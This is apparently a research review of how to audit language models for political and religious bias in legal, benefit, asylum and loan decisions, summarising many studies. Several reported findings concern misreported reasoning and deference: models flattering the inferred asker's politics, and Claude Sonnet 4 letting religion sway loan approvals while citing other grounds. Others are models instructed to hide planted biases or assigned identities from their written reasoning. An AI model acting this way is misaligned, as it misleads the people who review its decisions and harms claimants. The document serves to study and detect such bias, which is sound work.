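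The warehouse worker's audit does fairly well here because each version of her file goes into a fresh conversation, so the model never sees the pair. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, models answering in their own words described none of the single profiles as fairness tests. But the only cue in those profiles was a name, and a party membership on an unemployment form might stand out more. An auditor can check by asking the model in a separate session what the request was for, without offering answer choices. If the model mentions fairness tests for 30 per cent of the party versions and 2 per cent of the chess-club versions, the party cue is too conspicuous.

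### Who does the model think is asking?

A model's answers may also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, political questions in April 2026. The questions included 500 survey items on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 per cent of those items. When the request began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14 to 43 per cent. When the asker was presented as a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85 to 93 per cent.

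Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits of political leaning partly measure a model's deference to the person it infers is asking. When they asked the models to describe the unnamed asker, 94 per cent of the replies suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, 75 per cent of the models' replies indicated that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer.

A model might treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. They argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because the models attributed a preference for Democratic answers to the asker even when the prompt mentioned no party, and because the models that leaned furthest left at first moved furthest right. The second argument is weaker, since there were only six models and those that started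 furthest left had the most room to move right.

The experiment varied the asker's politics rather than a claimant's, and deference affects the two kinds of audit differently. In a paired-case audit, the same asker submits both versions of a case, so anything that raises or lowers both approval rates equally doesn't change the signed gap between them. Deference matters if it changes which claimant the model favours. For example, a model might favour Republican claimants by 3 points when its instructions name a Texas agency and Democratic claimants by 3 points when they name a Californian one. An audit that named no agency might then find no gap.

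A model may or may not treat claimants differently depending on the caseworker's apparent politics. An auditor can find out by using the agency's real instructions and varying the caseworker as well as the claimant. A first test needs only four combinations, pairing a Republican or Democratic claimant with a caseworker whose notes suggest one party or the other. If the size or direction of the gap in outcomes between claimants changes with the caseworker, a single figure for the model would be misleading.

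Sometimes the claimant is also the user, as in the Missouri legal-aid tool, where tenants type in their own problems. A model that defers to its user might give a tenant the answer she seems to want. Auditors of such tools should write the tenant's viewpoint into her own messages, because a third-person description of her might not produce the same deference.

### Will she win, or should she?

An agency might ask a model whether the warehouse worker will probably win her appeal, or whether she should win it. If referees have been harder on her party in the past, an accurate answer to the first question would give her a lower chance than someone outside her party with the same case. The answer to the second should not depend on her party. The distinction disappears in practice if a legal-aid office accepts only the clients a model predicts will win, because the prediction then decides who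 gets help, and it reflects the referees' bias.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), published in November, introduced a benchmark that tests this distinction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated its 697 scenarios, each with two people who had identical qualifications but differed in race, gender, class or age, usually several at once. Six models said both what was likely to happen to the two people and what should happen. In the criminal-justice scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 gave both people the same outcome every time when asked what should happen, but only 5 per cent of the time when asked what was likely. GPT-5.5 gave them the same outcome every time for both questions.

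Claude's predictions of unequal outcomes are not necessarily a fault, since such outcomes are well documented. But auditors who asked Claude what should happen would learn little about a tool that asks it to estimate the chance of success or the risk of fraud. The exact wording also matters. Deleting "likely" from a simplified prompt reduced the difference between GPT-OSS 120B's rates of equal treatment under the two questions from 51 percentage points to 6.

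The hiring and housing results are harder to interpret because only the "should" question included an instruction to select one person. Every model favoured whoever came first when it was forced to choose. In hiring, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a choice, it picked the person from the historically privileged group about 84 per cent of the time if that person came first, and the other person more than 95 per cent of the time if the order was reversed. If Bhargava and colleagues had used only the first order, they would have reported a strong bias towards privileged candidates. Averaged over both orders, the model's choices slightly favoured the other group.

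### Other differences between the test and the agency

Most of these tests used invented files and short prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested the effect of making a hiring prompt more realistic. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, models treated Black and white applicants almost equally. Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture raised Mistral Small's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these gaps favoured Black applicants.

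It is unclear which details cause such changes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert led some models to favour non-white applicants, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalize them. But when Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity-related phrases from the company description, the gap stayed about the same. More context does not always change the result either. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications and found that GPT-3.5 still rated women and minority applicants moderately higher after they reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts or replaced the Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

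The safest test for a claims agency uses the agency's full instructions and files as long and untidy as its real ones. If most of the test files are invented, a smaller set of altered real files would show whether the result carries over.

Many audits also turn off reasoning, the text that some models write to work through a problem before answering. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* turned it off wherever the service allowed. When the researchers turned it on for two models, the small rating advantage for Black job applicants shrank by almost 90 per cent, though the estimates were imprecise. Karvonen and Marks found that asking models to explain themselves first removed the gaps of 6 to 9 points, but a racial gap returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Reasoning may reduce bias, but not reliably, so the audit should use the same setting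 as the agency.

A model update can make an audit out of date even if the agency changes nothing. Lukk notes that companies regularly change the model behind a given name, and used dated versions where available. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models, according to *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. An agency can ask its supplier for a fixed version, or run an open-weight model, which stays the same until the agency replaces it.

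None of these experiments covered retrieved documents, which matter for a system like Nevada's that searches a database of law and earlier appeals. If the software searches using the whole file, the word "Republican" might bring up appeals about political jobs, and the model would then judge the two versions of the warehouse worker's case against different precedents. An auditor who pastes the same precedents into both versions would miss this. The auditor should run the search separately for each version and record what it returns. If the outcomes differ, repeating the test with identical documents will show whether the search caused the difference.

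The last difference is that staff can change the model's decisions. If the model has a 4-point gap and unbiased referees decide a quarter of the appeals afresh, the final gap is 3 points. But referees can also create a gap where the model has none. If the model recommends refusing 40 per cent of appeals from each party's volunteers, and referees overturn 10 per cent of those refusals for one party and 5 per cent for the other, the final approval rates differ by 2 points. An agency can test for this by giving referees practice files with the same draft ruling but different parties.

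### What an audit certifies

An audit result applies to the system configuration, claims and cues that were tested, and only to a stated precision. For Nevada, a defensible statement might be that a model version identified by date, with the state's own instructions, search and settings, approved Republican and Democratic volunteers at rates within 2 percentage points of each other across 2,000 appeals over missed shifts. This would not cover appeals by people who quit, or the referees' final rulings.

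An audit result for one sign of a claimant's politics might not hold for other signs of the same politics. Young and Matthews cite a study by Tonneau and others, based on 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model that never sees an applicant's name will pass a test that changes only names, even if it penalizes the same people for other details in their files. Likewise, a system could pass a test that changes only party membership and still penalize claimants for how they write about the government.

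The agency should repeat the audit whenever the model, instructions, search database or settings change. Between full audits, it could take a random sample of each month's real files, change the claimant's viewpoint, and run both versions through a copy of the live system so that the altered files never affect anyone's claim.

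## What have tests of legal decisions, intake and case summaries found?

No published audit appears to have measured viewpoint bias in a model that handles asylum, tenancy or tribunal claims. The closest evidence is a large criminal-law study that varied the stated religion and politics of defendants and victims and asked language models to sentence the defendants. Researchers have also tested whether a model favours a sympathetic defendant, and whether its summary of a letter depends on who signed it.

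### Sentencing in Chinese criminal cases

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started with 1,100 real Chinese judgments. Their legal experts listed 65 features that should not normally affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. These features had 161 possible values in total. The researchers inserted each value into each case to create JudiFair, a dataset of 177,100 case descriptions.

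Each viewpoint cue was a single blunt sentence. It described a defendant or victim as a member of the Communist Party, a member of one of the small legal parties that accept Communist leadership, or "a common citizen". Other versions described the person as a Muslim, Christian, Buddhist or atheist. Hu and colleagues prompted each model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to return only the crime, the verdict, and the type and length of sentence. They tested 16 models from 2024 and January 2025, most of them small or medium-sized, and ran 15 of them at temperature zero for the main analysis.

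Hu and colleagues used three measures. *Inconsistency* is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when a feature changes, averaged over all the features. It ranged from 7.5 per cent for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8 per cent for LFM 40B. It doesn't show which way the answers changed, and the researchers did not subtract a noise floor, so a high figure may only mean that a model's answers are erratic.

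*Bias* is the average change in one direction, and it comes closest to the signed gap in a paired-case audit. For each feature, they fitted the regression

ln(months + 1) = case effect + feature effect + error.

The case effect accounts for everything that differs between cases. The feature effect is then roughly the proportional change in the sentence when only that feature changes, so 0.03 means a sentence about 3 per cent longer.

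*Imbalanced inaccuracy* measures whether the size of the gap between the model's sentence and the real court's sentence depends on the feature. If courts gave men and women 150 months each, and a model predicted 100 months for men and 200 for women, the model would be biased, but its inaccuracy would be balanced because it would be wrong by 50 months for both.

The next table covers 12 of the models, run at temperature zero. It counts those in which a defendant's or victim's viewpoint changed the sentence with a p-value below 0.1, the threshold Hu and colleagues used. The baseline is a common citizen for politics and an atheist for religion.

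| Person described as | Models giving longer sentences | Models giving shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Communist defendant | 5 (by 2–9%) | 1 (by 6%) |
| Other-party defendant | 3 (by 2–6%) | 1 (by 4%) |
| Muslim defendant | 2 (by 1–2%) | 1 (by 5%) |
| Buddhist defendant | 1 (by 1%) | 2 (by 3–5%) |
| Christian defendant | 0 | 1 (by 7%) |
| Communist victim | 3 (by 2–7%) | 0 |
| Other-party victim | 3 (by 2–4%) | 0 |
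| Muslim victim | 3 (by 2–5%) | 0 |
| Buddhist victim | 2 (by 1–6%) | 1 (by 5%) |
| Christian victim | 2 (by 3–5%) | 1 (by 1%) |

The largest effect was in Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, which gave Communist defendants sentences 8.8 per cent longer, or about five months more on a five-year sentence. LFM 7B, a small American model, produced six of the eight results in the right-hand column. It was more lenient to Communists, members of other parties and followers of all three religions than to common citizens and atheists. Mistral Small 3 and DeepSeek's R1 32B showed no such difference for any of the ten descriptions.

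These averages can hide large changes for a few people. GLM 4 sentenced Communist defendants to 2.7 per cent more time, but changing a feature altered its answer in only 14 per cent of cases on average. If that also holds for party membership, being a Communist made no difference to most of these defendants' sentences and lengthened the rest by about a fifth on average.

### How much of this is chance?

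Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons for each model and found between 12 and 39 features with a significant effect, depending on the model. At their significance threshold of 0.1, about ten comparisons per model would look significant even if no feature had an effect.

To judge whether that was too many, they used what they call a Bernoulli test. They assumed that each comparison had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and calculated the probability of getting at least as many significant results by luck alone. That probability was close to zero for 14 of the 15 models and 25 per cent for LFM 40B, one of the two most erratic.

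The comparisons were not independent, because they used the same judgments and some shared a reference version. Chance therefore probably produces high counts of significant features more often than calculated, but it is still unlikely to explain a count as high as Phi 4's 39.

The bigger limitation for viewpoint is that the test pools all the features. A model could fail it because of the level of the court or the defendant's wealth, even if it treats every religion alike. The ten descriptions in the table give 120 comparisons across the 12 models. Of these, 32 are significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance alone.

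In JudiFair, Hu and colleagues also varied the season of the crime and its time of day (9 a.m. or 3 p.m.), which are close to placebo cues.

| Feature | Comparisons | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics of defendant or victim | 48 | 16 | 5 |
| Religion of defendant or victim | 72 | 16 | 7 |
| Time of day or season | 48 | 7 | 5 |

The models seem to respond more to politics than to an arbitrary detail. The evidence on religion is weaker, and 12 of the 16 significant results for religion come from three models. GLM 4 Flash gave Muslim defendants 1.1 per cent longer sentences than atheists, but it also gave 2.7 per cent shorter sentences for afternoon crimes than for morning ones. Because the time of the crime had a larger effect than religion, the 1.1 per cent difference is hard to interpret as hostility to Muslims.

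Three of the political results have p-values below 0.0005, and chance would rarely produce even one such result in 120 comparisons. In these three, Gemini Flash 1.5 gave longer sentences to Communist defendants, and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B and Llama 3.1 8B gave longer sentences when the victim was a Communist.

The result for defendants may have an innocent explanation: party membership may suggest that someone holds public office, which can matter legally in a corruption case. Hu and colleagues removed crimes of official misconduct, such as bribery, when they varied a defendant's occupation or education, but they list no such exclusion for politics. The comparison with a common citizen also does not show whether a model would favour one party over another.

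### What carries over to civil claims?

The models predicted sentences poorly, missing the real sentence by an average of 65 months. Viewpoint cues changed this error by less than five months in every model. LFM 7B's error was 4.9 months smaller for Communist defendants, probably because the models tended to sentence too harshly and this one was more lenient to Communists. A claims agency that checked only accuracy could mistake such favouritism for better performance.

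Models with smaller errors also had more biases that were statistically significant. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn real courts' prejudices as they learn to predict real sentences. But the same pattern could arise because erratic answers make a bias harder to detect. Fewer biases were significant when Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, but for the same reason, this does not show that the models became fairer.

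Hu and colleagues' tables also give less support than their text suggests to the idea that the models copy human judges. They write that the models generally treated female defendants more leniently, as earlier research found human decision-makers do. But nine of the 12 models showed a significant difference by sex, and six of those nine gave women longer sentences. An agency therefore can't safely assume that a model's bias will run in the same direction as its staff's.

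These percentages don't transfer to civil claims. A slight bias can lengthen any criminal sentence by 3 per cent, but most benefit claims are either granted or refused, so it would change the result only in close cases. Compensation awards are more like sentences, because the amount can vary. Membership of the ruling party in a one-party state also has no equivalent in Nevada, and the models tested are far behind those an agency would buy now.

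The study is still good evidence that one irrelevant sentence in a real case file can consistently shift a model's decisions in one direction, and that the direction can differ between models. It also supports testing the caseworker's viewpoint, not only the claimant's. Mistral Small 3 showed no difference by the religion or politics of defendants or victims, but its sentences were 10.5 per cent longer when the file described the presiding judge as a Communist, and 9.3 per cent longer when it described the judge as a Muslim instead of an atheist.

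### Does a sympathetic party do better?

Experiments on sympathy are useful here because they test whether a model can ignore legally irrelevant facts about a person, although a claimant can win sympathy without revealing any political or religious view. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran the original experiment on 31 American federal judges, who each decided a simulated appeal against a war-crimes conviction.

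Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. When the precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it every time for the unsympathetic defendant but only 40 per cent of the time for the sympathetic one. These percentages are rough because each group had so few judges.

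In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that it followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. The journal version (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports 25 runs of each of the four combinations of defendant (sympathetic or unsympathetic) and precedent (for or against the conviction). When precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and in 24 for the unsympathetic one. When precedent went against the conviction, GPT-4o still upheld it about three quarters of the time.

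GPT-4o behaved more like the law students in a follow-up experiment than like the judges. Posner and Saran treat this as a sign that the model is a worse judge, because experienced judges sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule. That argument is less persuasive for routine benefit claims, where most people would want an official to apply the same rule to a likeable claimant and a rude one.

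The newer models gave mixed results. Posner and Saran tested four of them on the full documents, each at two temperatures.

| Model | Effect of sympathy at temperature 0.7 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sympathetic defendant did worse | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | Sympathetic defendant did better | Sympathetic defendant did better |
| GPT-4.1 | None | Sympathetic defendant did better |

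"None" here means no statistically significant effect. Two models changed category when the temperature changed, so some of these results may be noise. Precedent had the expected effect in seven of the eight tests. In the eighth, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.7 tended to decide against the precedent.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it could not hold all the documents at once and had to work partly from summaries. But they also write that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. A difference between the models seems at least as likely to explain this.

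Instructions changed GPT-4o's behaviour in ways that were hard to predict. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it still did not favour the sympathetic defendant, but it stopped responding to precedent. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it became more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the human judges had done.

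These results come from a single appeal and may not hold for others. The two defendants also differed in ethnicity, remorse and respect for the court, so where a model treated them differently, it is unclear which difference was the cause.

The most useful finding for auditors may be that none of the human judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their rulings, even though it strongly affected their decisions. An auditor who read only the explanations would have concluded that sympathy played no part. GPT-4o did not mention sympathy either, but that was consistent with its decisions.

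### Legal-aid intake

The 2024 Missouri study remains the main published test of using a model for legal intake, or deciding which cases get a lawyer, though its models are long out of date. It did not test fairness, and no later study appears to have done so.

The Missouri results indicate that a small audit of this kind of tool would reveal much more by comparing follow-up questions than by comparing denials. If half the tenants had supported each party, the 3 wrongful denials could have produced a gap of at most 1.6 percentage points between the parties, while the 83 needless follow-up questions could have produced a gap of up to 43 points.

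### Summaries of letters from the public

American agencies must consider public comments on proposed regulations, and some now use AI to process them. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, tested whether AI summaries of a comment depend on who wrote it. They took 182 real comments on two environmental proposals, removed signs of the writers' identity, and added an opening line with a new name and occupation. The names suggested different races and genders, and the occupation was either financial analyst or street vendor. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta produced more than 106,000 summaries.

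Only occupation made a consistent difference. When the comment came from a street vendor, the summary preserved less of its meaning, used simpler language and had a different emotional tone. This held for every model, name and prompt tested, though the size of the difference varied by provider. Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to come from particular names.

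The study was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, so a consistent effect is not necessarily large. But the effect appeared even though neither occupation had any obvious connection to the regulations. Kim and colleagues did not vary the commenters' politics or religion, so a party membership might have a similar effect on a summary of the warehouse worker's appeal, or none.

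Adding spelling and grammar mistakes to some of the weaker comments barely changed the summaries. This is mildly reassuring for claimants who write poorly, but it does not rule out bias against political or religious phrasing.

Their method would work for viewpoint with little change, since the opening line could name a political party or a church instead of an occupation. The measure of meaning would need more work, because Kim and colleagues scored how closely each summary matched the original text overall. "She gave notice" and "she claims to have given notice" would probably score almost the same, but the second could cause the warehouse worker to lose her appeal. An auditor should list the facts that matter to each claim beforehand and check whether the summary states, omits or casts doubt on each one.

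### Asylum summaries

In one task in Mohammad and Sheikh's MIRAGE benchmark, a model receives a refugee's case file and writes a one-paragraph summary for the official who will decide the claim. The file has five versions, which differ only in the phrase that identifies the applicant as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Mohammad and Sheikh describe the numbers in their results table as "illustrative placeholders", so for now MIRAGE provides a test design but no findings.

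Unlike most audits, MIRAGE tests how news articles in the prompt affect the model's output. For 200 of its 1,200 basic prompts, it includes versions with no articles, neutral articles, articles about conflicts more than three years ago, and articles about conflicts in the past 30 days. Asylum officials routinely consult reports on an applicant's country, so a model that summarises claims may well be given similar material. Comparing the versions would show whether news of recent conflicts changes how the model describes a Muslim applicant.

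Swapping only the claimant's religion is harder to justify in asylum cases than in MIRAGE's other tasks, such as lending and hiring, because a Christian and a Muslim from the same country may face different dangers. A fairer test would also change the country or the persecutor to keep the threat equally serious.

A difference in wording matters only if it affects the official who reads it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning asylum officers to read one summary or the other from a matched pair, then comparing how often each group grants the claim. If the religion and the danger were restated identically above both summaries, any reliable difference in the grant rate would come from how the model wrote them.

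## What have tests of loans, benefits and insurance claims found?

Researchers have measured how an applicant's religion affects a model's decisions on loans, but not on asylum or tenancy claims. The broadest early study, by Tamkin and colleagues, tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision but varied only race, gender and age, so it does not show how the model treated religious or political claimants.

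The main evidence comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, in which Arcuschin and colleagues had seven models from 2025 decide loan applications. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants more often when their files listed a minority religion, and it rarely cited religion as a reason.

### How the search for unstated factors works

An unstated factor is a feature that changes a model's decision but that the model does not cite as a basis for it in its written reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues built software that looks for such factors without a hand-written list of candidates. They ran it on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, which included the applicant's job, income, credit score and reason for borrowing. The model under test played a loan officer, wrote out its reasoning and approved or rejected each application.

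The software first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and takes three from each. Another model, OpenAI's o3, uses those 30 applications to generate a list of features that might sway a biased human, with one edit to strengthen each feature and one to weaken it. It generated 256 features for loans. Because o3 is not given the tested model's decisions, it cannot choose features for having produced a gap.

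The software then removes duplicates, and a second model writes two versions of each application for every remaining cue. A third model checks a sample of the pairs and discards any cue whose versions too often differ in another way that could matter. For loans, 152 cues were left.

Next, the tested model decides the original applications. If it cites a cue as a reason in more than 30 per cent of them, the software drops that cue because the model already discloses its use. For each remaining cue, the tested model decides both versions of the applications, starting with 200 applications and adding more in stages. Another model then reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped, and the software drops the cue if the reasoning cites it in more than 30 per cent of those pairs. For the cues that are left, the software uses McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction to check whether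 the flips favour one side.

Claude Sonnet 4 cited 127 of the 152 cues too often for them to count as unstated factors, 68 in its ordinary decisions and 59 in its flipped ones. Another 22 had no significant effect. Of the three unstated factors that remained, two concerned race or ethnicity and one was religion.

### Religion and Claude Sonnet 4

Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with a minority-religion cue than with a majority-religion one. The published figures imply that about 355 applications were approved in one version and rejected in the other. The minority-religion version was the one approved in about 224 of these, and the majority-religion version in about 131. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in fewer than one in a million audits.

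The model cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the flipped decisions. In one pair that Arcuschin and colleagues print, it rejected one version on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so a supervisor who read only one would have no reason for suspicion.

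The results table reports a religious bias in one of the seven models, Claude, but doesn't show whether the other six (two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and QwQ-32B) have one. It records only that they "verbalized" religion. According to an appendix, this means either that the model cited religion so often in ordinary decisions that the software never compared the paired versions, or that it cited religion in too many of the flipped pairs. The table gives no size or direction for these six models, so they may treat religions equally or may have a larger gap than Claude's.

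The filter can also count a disclaimer as a reason. Under the study's definition, a model that writes that religion is "not a factor" has cited it. Grok often similarly described applicants' demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Either an even-handed or a biased model could write such a sentence.

Arcuschin and colleagues dropped cues that the model openly cited, which makes sense because they wanted to know what a reader of the reasoning would miss. A lender has less reason to drop them, because American credit law forbids religious discrimination whether or not the lender admits to it. A lender should run the paired comparison for every viewpoint cue and report both the difference in outcomes and how often the model cited the cue.

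### How solid is the 3.7-point gap?

The religion result depends more than most on the choice of a 30 per cent threshold. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the software would have dropped religion for Claude too, so the study would have reported no unstated religious factor in any model. The study would still have reported Claude's preference for applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority, which Claude cited in only 1.7 per cent of flipped decisions.

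The exact threshold matters little for most cues. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated citation rates in flipped decisions for 1,185 combinations of cue and model, and only 8.2 per cent of those rates fell between 20 and 40 per cent. The model used to judge whether a reason had been cited agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples and tended to mark citations where the readers found none. The true rate for religion may therefore be somewhat below 12.4 per cent.

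They also tested the software on planted disparities by instructing Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject according to a particular cue and to hide this in its reasoning. The software caught 34 of 40 such biases. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified the model as having cited the cue, a mistake that was most likely with ethnicity and religion. This success rate does not apply to a gap of 3 or 4 points, because the model was told to follow the cue every time.

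Some of the pairs may also have been flawed. The quality check removed 39 of 191 loan cues, and 167 of 257 cues in a parallel test of hiring. For instance, a cue meant to vary the prestige of a job applicant's school often also changed a bachelor's degree to a two-year degree. But a cue could pass with up to a quarter of its sampled pairs rated as flawed. The printed loan example gives a Hindu affiliation to a man called Miguel Garcia, a combination that Arcuschin and colleagues call unlikely.

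The category "minority religion" is probably a bigger problem than any single odd pair. It can cover several faiths, so a preference for Hindus could hide a penalty for Muslims. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have inferred ethnicity from faith, and it approved applicants 6.0 points more often when the text described them as belonging to an ethnic minority. Stating the applicant's ethnicity in every version would help separate the effects of faith and ethnicity. Without a placebo cue, it is unclear whether the model raised approvals for minority faiths or lowered them for majority ones.

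If this software finds no bias, that is weak evidence that none exists. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B and found a gender gap every time but an ethnic gap only twice. When more than one run found the same bias, its direction was always the same.

### One religion against another

An appendix compares particular religions in the same kind of loan decision, using the much older GPT-3.5-turbo. Some versions of the decision stated the applicant's religion, and others only suggested it through a name. The table lists the statistically significant comparisons.

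| Cue | Approved more often | Approved less often | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated religion | Muslim | Jewish | 4.2 and 5.7 (two experiments) |
| Stated religion | Muslim | Buddhist | 4.2 |
| Stated religion | Muslim | Christian | 3.2 |
| Name | Muslim | Christian | 3.5 |
| Name | Muslim | Hindu | 3.0 |
| Name | Buddhist | Muslim | 3.2 |
| Name | Buddhist | Christian | 4.6 |
| Name | Buddhist | Hindu | 4.8 |

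Muslims did better than Buddhists when the file stated the religion and worse when only a name suggested it. Names also suggest nationality and ethnicity, which may explain the reversal. An auditor who used only one type of cue would have reported a preference that reverses with the other type.

These gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated, because a list of significant results over-represents comparisons in which chance enlarged the difference. The appendix labels three of the gaps as openly stated biases, although the model cited religion in only 9 to 11 per cent of cases, far below the 30 per cent threshold. That inconsistency affects the labels but not the gaps. The researchers also ran one of the two experiments in Arabic and Russian, and found no significant religious comparison in either language.

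Another appendix reports a test of Gemma 2 9B that, unusually, included atheists. None of the religious comparisons was statistically significant, but the estimates were so imprecise that the test could have missed a gap as large as Claude's. In one version, Christian applicants did 5.6 points worse, and even that difference could have been chance.

### Do models favour minority religions?

Claude Sonnet 4's results fit the description in this one task, but GPT-3.5-turbo's fit it only in part. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured Muslims and Buddhists over Christians, but also Muslims over Jews and Buddhists over Hindus, although all four groups are minorities in the United States. In the Chinese sentencing study, two models gave Muslim defendants slightly longer sentences than the atheist baseline, and one gave them shorter sentences.

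The results for race are more uniform. Excluding Grok, all 21 unstated racial or ethnic factors across the loan, hiring and university-admission tasks favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that companies may have overcorrected when training models not to discriminate, though they say they have no direct evidence for this. Overcorrection could also explain Claude's religion gap, but it is a less convincing explanation for why a model would rank one minority faith below another.

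A lender therefore can't predict from a faith's minority status whether bias will help or hurt its members. It also can't average all the minority faiths together, because they may differ from each other as much as any of them differs from Christianity.

Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University offer a possible reason for the disagreement between models. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), they studied how much models trust people in five situations, including making a loan, giving a donation and hiring a babysitter. They described each person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and varied demographic traits, including religion. According to the university's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People*, they compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions with those of about a thousand people.

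Models and people both generally lent more to applicants who seemed competent and honest. Religion, age and gender also shifted some of the models' decisions, particularly in the financial situations, and these biases varied considerably between models.

The models also differed in how they weighed benevolence. In the loan and donation tasks, some counted it strongly in the person's favour, while others gave it little weight or counted it against the person once competence and integrity were taken into account. If models treat regular worship as a sign of kindness, it could raise an applicant's chances with one lender's model and lower them with another's. Lerman and Dover did not test whether this happens. An auditor could do so by adding the same evidence of character, such as a long record of repaying loans on time, to every version and checking whether the religious gap shrinks.

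### What about an applicant's politics?

Arcuschin and colleagues report no unstated factors that concern an applicant's politics. The software can find only factors that o3 proposes, and loan applications seldom mention a party. Users can add their own factors, however, so a lender could use the same method to test whether party membership affects decisions. The main experiments, with seven models and three tasks, cost about $5,000 in fees, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

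The only political experiment in the appendices assigned a political identity to the model rather than to a claimant. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, then asked whether it agreed with statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz. When they also told it to hide the identity, its agreement rate was 14.5 percentage points higher as a Democrat and 23.4 points higher as a Republican than with no assigned identity, and it never mentioned the identity in its reasoning. Without that instruction, it mentioned being a Democrat 67 per cent of the time and being a Republican 18 per cent of the time.

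This suggests that if an agency tells a model never to mention a claimant's politics, politics might disappear from the written reasons but still affect the decision. The finding does not show how the model would treat a Republican borrower.

### Advice about benefits

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied how chatbots answer people who ask whether they qualify for a benefit. They took 8,011 real chatbot conversations from a public dataset that records each user's background, and added a new question to the end of each. The 100 benefits questions covered 50 American programmes and stated the facts needed to judge eligibility, so any difference in the answers to a question had to come from the earlier conversation.

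The researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and compared people by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, and region of birth and residence, but not by politics. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible, although gender was irrelevant to the rules.

The study also covered medical, legal, salary and politically charged questions. In general, both models' answers across these subjects were particularly sensitive to the user's religion, age and region. For some of these groups and subjects, answers differed significantly on at least half of the questions.

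That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts differences in either direction, and about one question in twenty would qualify by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Consistent differences across a whole subject were small. For gender and ethnicity, they were roughly 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale for the yes-or-no questions, which would move a 50 per cent chance by about 2.5 percentage points at most.

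The religion results are also the hardest to interpret. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for age and ethnicity when they estimated the effect of gender, but only for the type of conversation when they estimated the effect of religion. If the Muslims in the dataset were younger than the Christians or lived in different countries, those differences could explain some of the apparent effect of religion. Many of the conversations were about the user's values or a controversial topic, so some users may have told the chatbot what they believed.

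Using what people actually wrote makes the method more realistic, but it lacks the exact match of a paired-case audit, because two users differ in far more than religion. An auditor could combine the approaches by taking a real conversation, changing only the sentences that reveal the user's faith, and asking the same question about eligibility. This would suit a tool that advises people before they apply, such as the Missouri legal-aid one.

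### Religious language in financial advice

A model can write differently for people of different religions and still give them all the same recommendation. For *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The adviser and the client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion. Starting in May 2025, three researchers each ran every prompt, producing 432 emails.

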